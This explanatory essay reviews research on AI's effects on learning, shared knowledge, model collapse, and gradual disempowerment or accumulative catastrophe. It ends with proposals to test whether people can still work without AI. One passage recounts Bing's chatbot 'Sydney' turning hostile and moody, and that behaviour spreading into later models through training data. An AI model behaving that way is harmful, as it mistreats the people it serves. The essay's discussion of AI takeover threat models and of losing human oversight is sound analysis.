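The effect of AI on learning seems to depend on whether it does the part of the work that people learn from. In Contractor and Reyes's trial, most students who used AI asked it to explain things, and the few who asked it to write for them had lost their advantage a week later. Shen and Tamkin found that programmers who asked for explanations scored far better than those who delegated everything. These comparisons are weak on their own, since more motivated people may choose to ask for explanations. Bastani's trial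 is better evidence because the researchers decided who got the chatbot that gave hints.

No trial has followed people for years, so nobody knows whether small losses in learning accumulate. Across a profession, they could accumulate slowly. Suppose a country has 1,000 specialists who can work without AI. Each year 50 of them retire and 50 newly trained specialists replace them, but only half of the new ones can work without it. After ten years, 750 specialists can. If training takes ten years, the people already in training could bring the number close to 500, even if the country fixes its courses at that point. Most patients would not notice the decline as long as the AI kept working.

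### Similar ideas and fewer shared sources

AI can improve individuals' work while reducing variety across the group. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser reported an experiment in which some writers could get story ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories more highly on average, but the stories were more alike than those written without AI. Contractor and Reyes found no such increase in similarity among their students' essays, although AI had clearly written some of the text. This may be because students writing about a set topic from the same introductory reading have less room to differ than people inventing stories.

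Uniformity makes mistakes harder to correct because people who take their ideas from the same model may all overlook the same ones. The problem gets worse if they stop consulting other sources.

Stack Overflow is a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated in 2024 that activity there fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT came out, compared with similar sites whose users had less access to it. In *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026), junior developers describe asking AI before they try forums or documentation. In 12 of 13 accounts, they had also stopped asking senior colleagues how to write a piece of code. These are recollections from a handful of people, but they are consistent with the estimated decline in Stack Overflow activity.

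When a chatbot answers a programmer privately, it saves that programmer a few minutes but leaves no answer for other programmers to find. Shared knowledge can shrink this way without anyone deciding that it should, as New England's coastal marshes did.

### When models learn from other models

Much of what AI models have learned comes from text that people wrote, and AI now writes a growing share of new text. If each generation of models trains mainly on the previous generation's output, quality can decline over time. Researchers call this model collapse.

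Rare information tends to disappear first when AI models learn from text written by earlier models. Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a certain disease, and each new model learns from 1,000 texts that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the new model learns nothing about the disease, and the texts it writes for the next model won't mention it either. These losses accumulate because nothing in the process restores the missing information.

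In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly retrained a small language model on its own output. By the ninth generation, the model produced a list of jackrabbits in response to a prompt about medieval architecture. It degraded much less when they kept a tenth of the original human text in each generation's training data.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues worked out why old data helps so much, using a simple statistical model. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, every generation adds the same amount to the expected squared error, so after 100 generations the error is 100 times as large as after one. If the output joins a growing pile that still contains the original data, the nth batch makes up only 1/n of the pile and adds only 1/n² as much error. The total is then

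1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds about 1.65, however many generations follow. This is a rare case in which a limit on each step also limits the total, because the steps themselves keep shrinking.

Language models are more complicated than this, but developers can keep their old data and filter new text. In programming and mathematics, a computer can check much of what a model writes before another model learns from it. So a general collapse of AI models doesn't look likely. Old data is less help with things that happen after it was collected. If programmers stop discussing new software in public, text from 2022 can't replace what they would have written.

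### When resilience runs down

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes how smaller harms could end in a catastrophe from which humanity never recovers. Under this "accumulative hypothesis", many lesser disruptions gradually weaken markets, democratic institutions and public trust until they collapse under a shock they could once have absorbed. Most writers on such risks have instead imagined a decisive event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent AI.

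As a small-scale example, suppose one crew would need 180 days to restore electricity after a storm, and the local hospital has fuel for five days. With 60 trained crews, the power company restores power in three days. If it relies on automation and lets the number fall to 20, the same storm causes a nine-day blackout. The danger begins when the company drops below 36 crews, because repairs would then take longer than the hospital's fuel lasts, but nothing goes wrong until a storm hits.

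Kasirzadeh's own scenario is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda has made it hard for people to agree on facts, and attackers use household devices to launch cyberattacks. Surveillance has spread to democracies as well as dictatorships, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven attack cuts off electricity on three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust their governments riot, and countries are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

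Kasirzadeh acknowledges that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. But she argues that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains. The pandemic shows that trouble can spread everywhere, but it is an odd example of collapse, since most economies recovered within a few years. Interconnection can also bring help from places less badly affected.

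Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh considers the complexity an advantage, because it directs attention to thresholds and early warning signs that a simpler account would leave out. That is a good reason to look for them, but not evidence that they exist. She notes in a footnote that researchers still have to model the feedback loops and check the models against historical data and experiments. Until they do, her scenario shows how an accumulative catastrophe could happen, but not how likely one is.

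### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a permanent loss that could happen without a trigger or an AI that tries to seize power. They observe that governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people can vote, strike or stop buying a product, and partly because these institutions depend on people. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent.

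Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. About 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep employing people lose business to companies that don't. Wages then stop being the main way people get money, and businesses have less reason to produce what people want. Companies and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more likely.

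Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues compare the future to states that live on oil revenue and can ignore their citizens. If most tax comes from the profits of AI companies, a government has less reason to educate people or keep them content. Soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd, but a government with automated forces wouldn't need their cooperation.

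Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that ruined its followers usually died out with them, whereas AI systems could keep repeating it. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes became moody and hostile and called itself Sydney. Published conversations with it entered the training data of later models, and it became easy to make other companies' models behave the same way.

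Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on the economy, culture or the state to protect people from failures in the others can backfire. If people lose their wages, the state can tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens then depend on the state for their living while it no longer depends on their taxes. If AI spreads propaganda throughout the culture, the state can regulate it, but this gives officials more power over what citizens learn about the state. Companies that profit from automation can also pay for lobbying and advertising against any limits on it.

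In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but decide very little. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy, and people can no longer get even basic necessities. Hungary's voters could still remove the government that had weakened their courts, partly because the state needed people to run it and count the votes.

The argument for gradual disempowerment doesn't require anyone to lose a skill. A translator can be as good as ever and still lose every client to a cheaper machine. Liu and colleagues present their experiments as evidence for gradual disempowerment, but a six-point drop on fraction problems is almost no evidence about whether governments will continue to need citizens. Lost skills would mainly make it harder for people to take the work back.

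### Would people let it happen?

People may notice that they are losing influence to AI and stop it. Governments agreed to phase out CFCs, even though any country that kept making them could have gained business. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be harder to limit because companies and countries would give up more by holding back, and so would have more reason to evade the limits. A country that held back alone might protect its own citizens but lose influence to countries that didn't. This is a serious objection, but it shows only that coordination would be difficult. Kulveit and colleagues still recommend taxes on AI revenue and mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, though they expect such limits to serve mostly as stopgaps.

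Two centuries of automation have made people much richer, which also seems to count against those who expect AI to displace human workers. They reply that a loom or a calculator took over one kind of task and left people free to move to others, whereas AI may eventually do nearly all of them. The disagreement is about whether people will keep some work that they do better or more cheaply, or that customers prefer a human to do. Today's wages can't settle this, because in the simplified future that Kulveit and colleagues sketch, wages rise for a while and then collapse before automation is complete.

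The argument is weakest on how strongly economy, state and culture affect one another. Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to think that each can damage the others, but they don't estimate by how much, and they list the location of any tipping points as an open question. The comparison with oil states is also uncertain. Norway remained a democracy after becoming rich on oil, although its democracy was already well established. A 2011 study by the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic, though others have disputed this result. Retired people also have considerable political influence in many democracies, though they no longer work or serve in the army, but Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these states still need the rest of their population.

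Christiano once argued, however, that if AI systems faithfully serve their owners, people who own a tenth of the world's resources can keep roughly a tenth of the influence by having their AI copy whatever strategy works for others. He listed many ways in which this could fail. The argument also offers little to people who own nothing except their ability to work. Kulveit and colleagues add that ownership may not be enough even for the rich, citing Beren Millidge's example of English landowners who lost power to industrialists.

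AI might also make people better at overseeing institutions. Sánchez describes a Swedish breast screening trial of more than 100,000 women, in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Kulveit and colleagues suggest better forecasting tools and AI delegates that could argue for people's interests, but they worry that people will need yet more AI to check what the AI decided.

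Another trial in Sánchez's review shows why an employer might not keep the human checker. Doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 92%. A hospital that cared only about that score would remove the doctors from diagnosis, even though they might be the only people who could notice when the model was wrong.

### Testing what people can still do

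Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major company decisions that AI makes, the share of popular culture that people create and the complexity of laws. These measures would track how much AI does, but not what people could still do without it. A company might let AI set all its prices and still have staff who could take over immediately, while another that automated only half its pricing might have dismissed everyone who knew how to do it.

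Testing staff without the system is a more direct indicator. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* argues for testing people after the assistance ends, since good results with AI can hide a loss of skill. The size of the drop when AI is switched off isn't enough to show such a loss, because a better AI makes the drop larger even if the staff's skill hasn't changed. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) raises a related problem with comparing students' AI-assisted assignments with their supervised exams, which also differ in format and stakes. A hospital needs to compare unaided work now with unaided work on similar patients before AI arrived.

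To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 unaided examinations in each period. If the rate fell by only one point a year, detecting the change from one year to the next would take more than 31,000 examinations in each year. Comparing the rate after six years with the original rate would again take about 820 in each period. An inspector who compared each year only with the year before could therefore miss the whole decline.

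Staff should be tested on some simulated patients for whom errors have been planted in the AI's output, to see whether they catch them. Institutions can also run a service without AI for a day, as a drill, and record what they can't do. Such tests take time and may give some people worse service, so managers will be tempted to drop them once the AI has worked well for a few years.

An unrecoverable loss of skill would be suggested by a fall in unaided performance that remains after people have had time to practise again. Recovery within weeks would be evidence against such a loss, and the Norwegian trial provides weak evidence against it. It would be much more worrying if new doctors never reached the old standard, even with extra training, than if experienced doctors got out of practice.

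Judging whether people are losing influence requires different evidence. Suppose labour's share of income fell from 60% to 40% in some countries and held steady in others. Kulveit and colleagues' argument would gain support if governments in the first group then became less responsive to voters and attempts to reverse this failed more often. It would lose support if citizens in that group could still pass and enforce laws that the largest AI companies opposed. Economic growth would be weak evidence either way, because Kulveit and colleagues expect it even in the futures they fear.

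Smaller tests will come sooner, when a ministry or company tries to take back a decision it had handed to an AI system. If it can do so with reasonable effort and expense, its dependence was reversible. If it has to give up because nobody there can still do the work and nobody is left to teach it, it has lost its recovery capacity, whether or not the same happens to a whole society.
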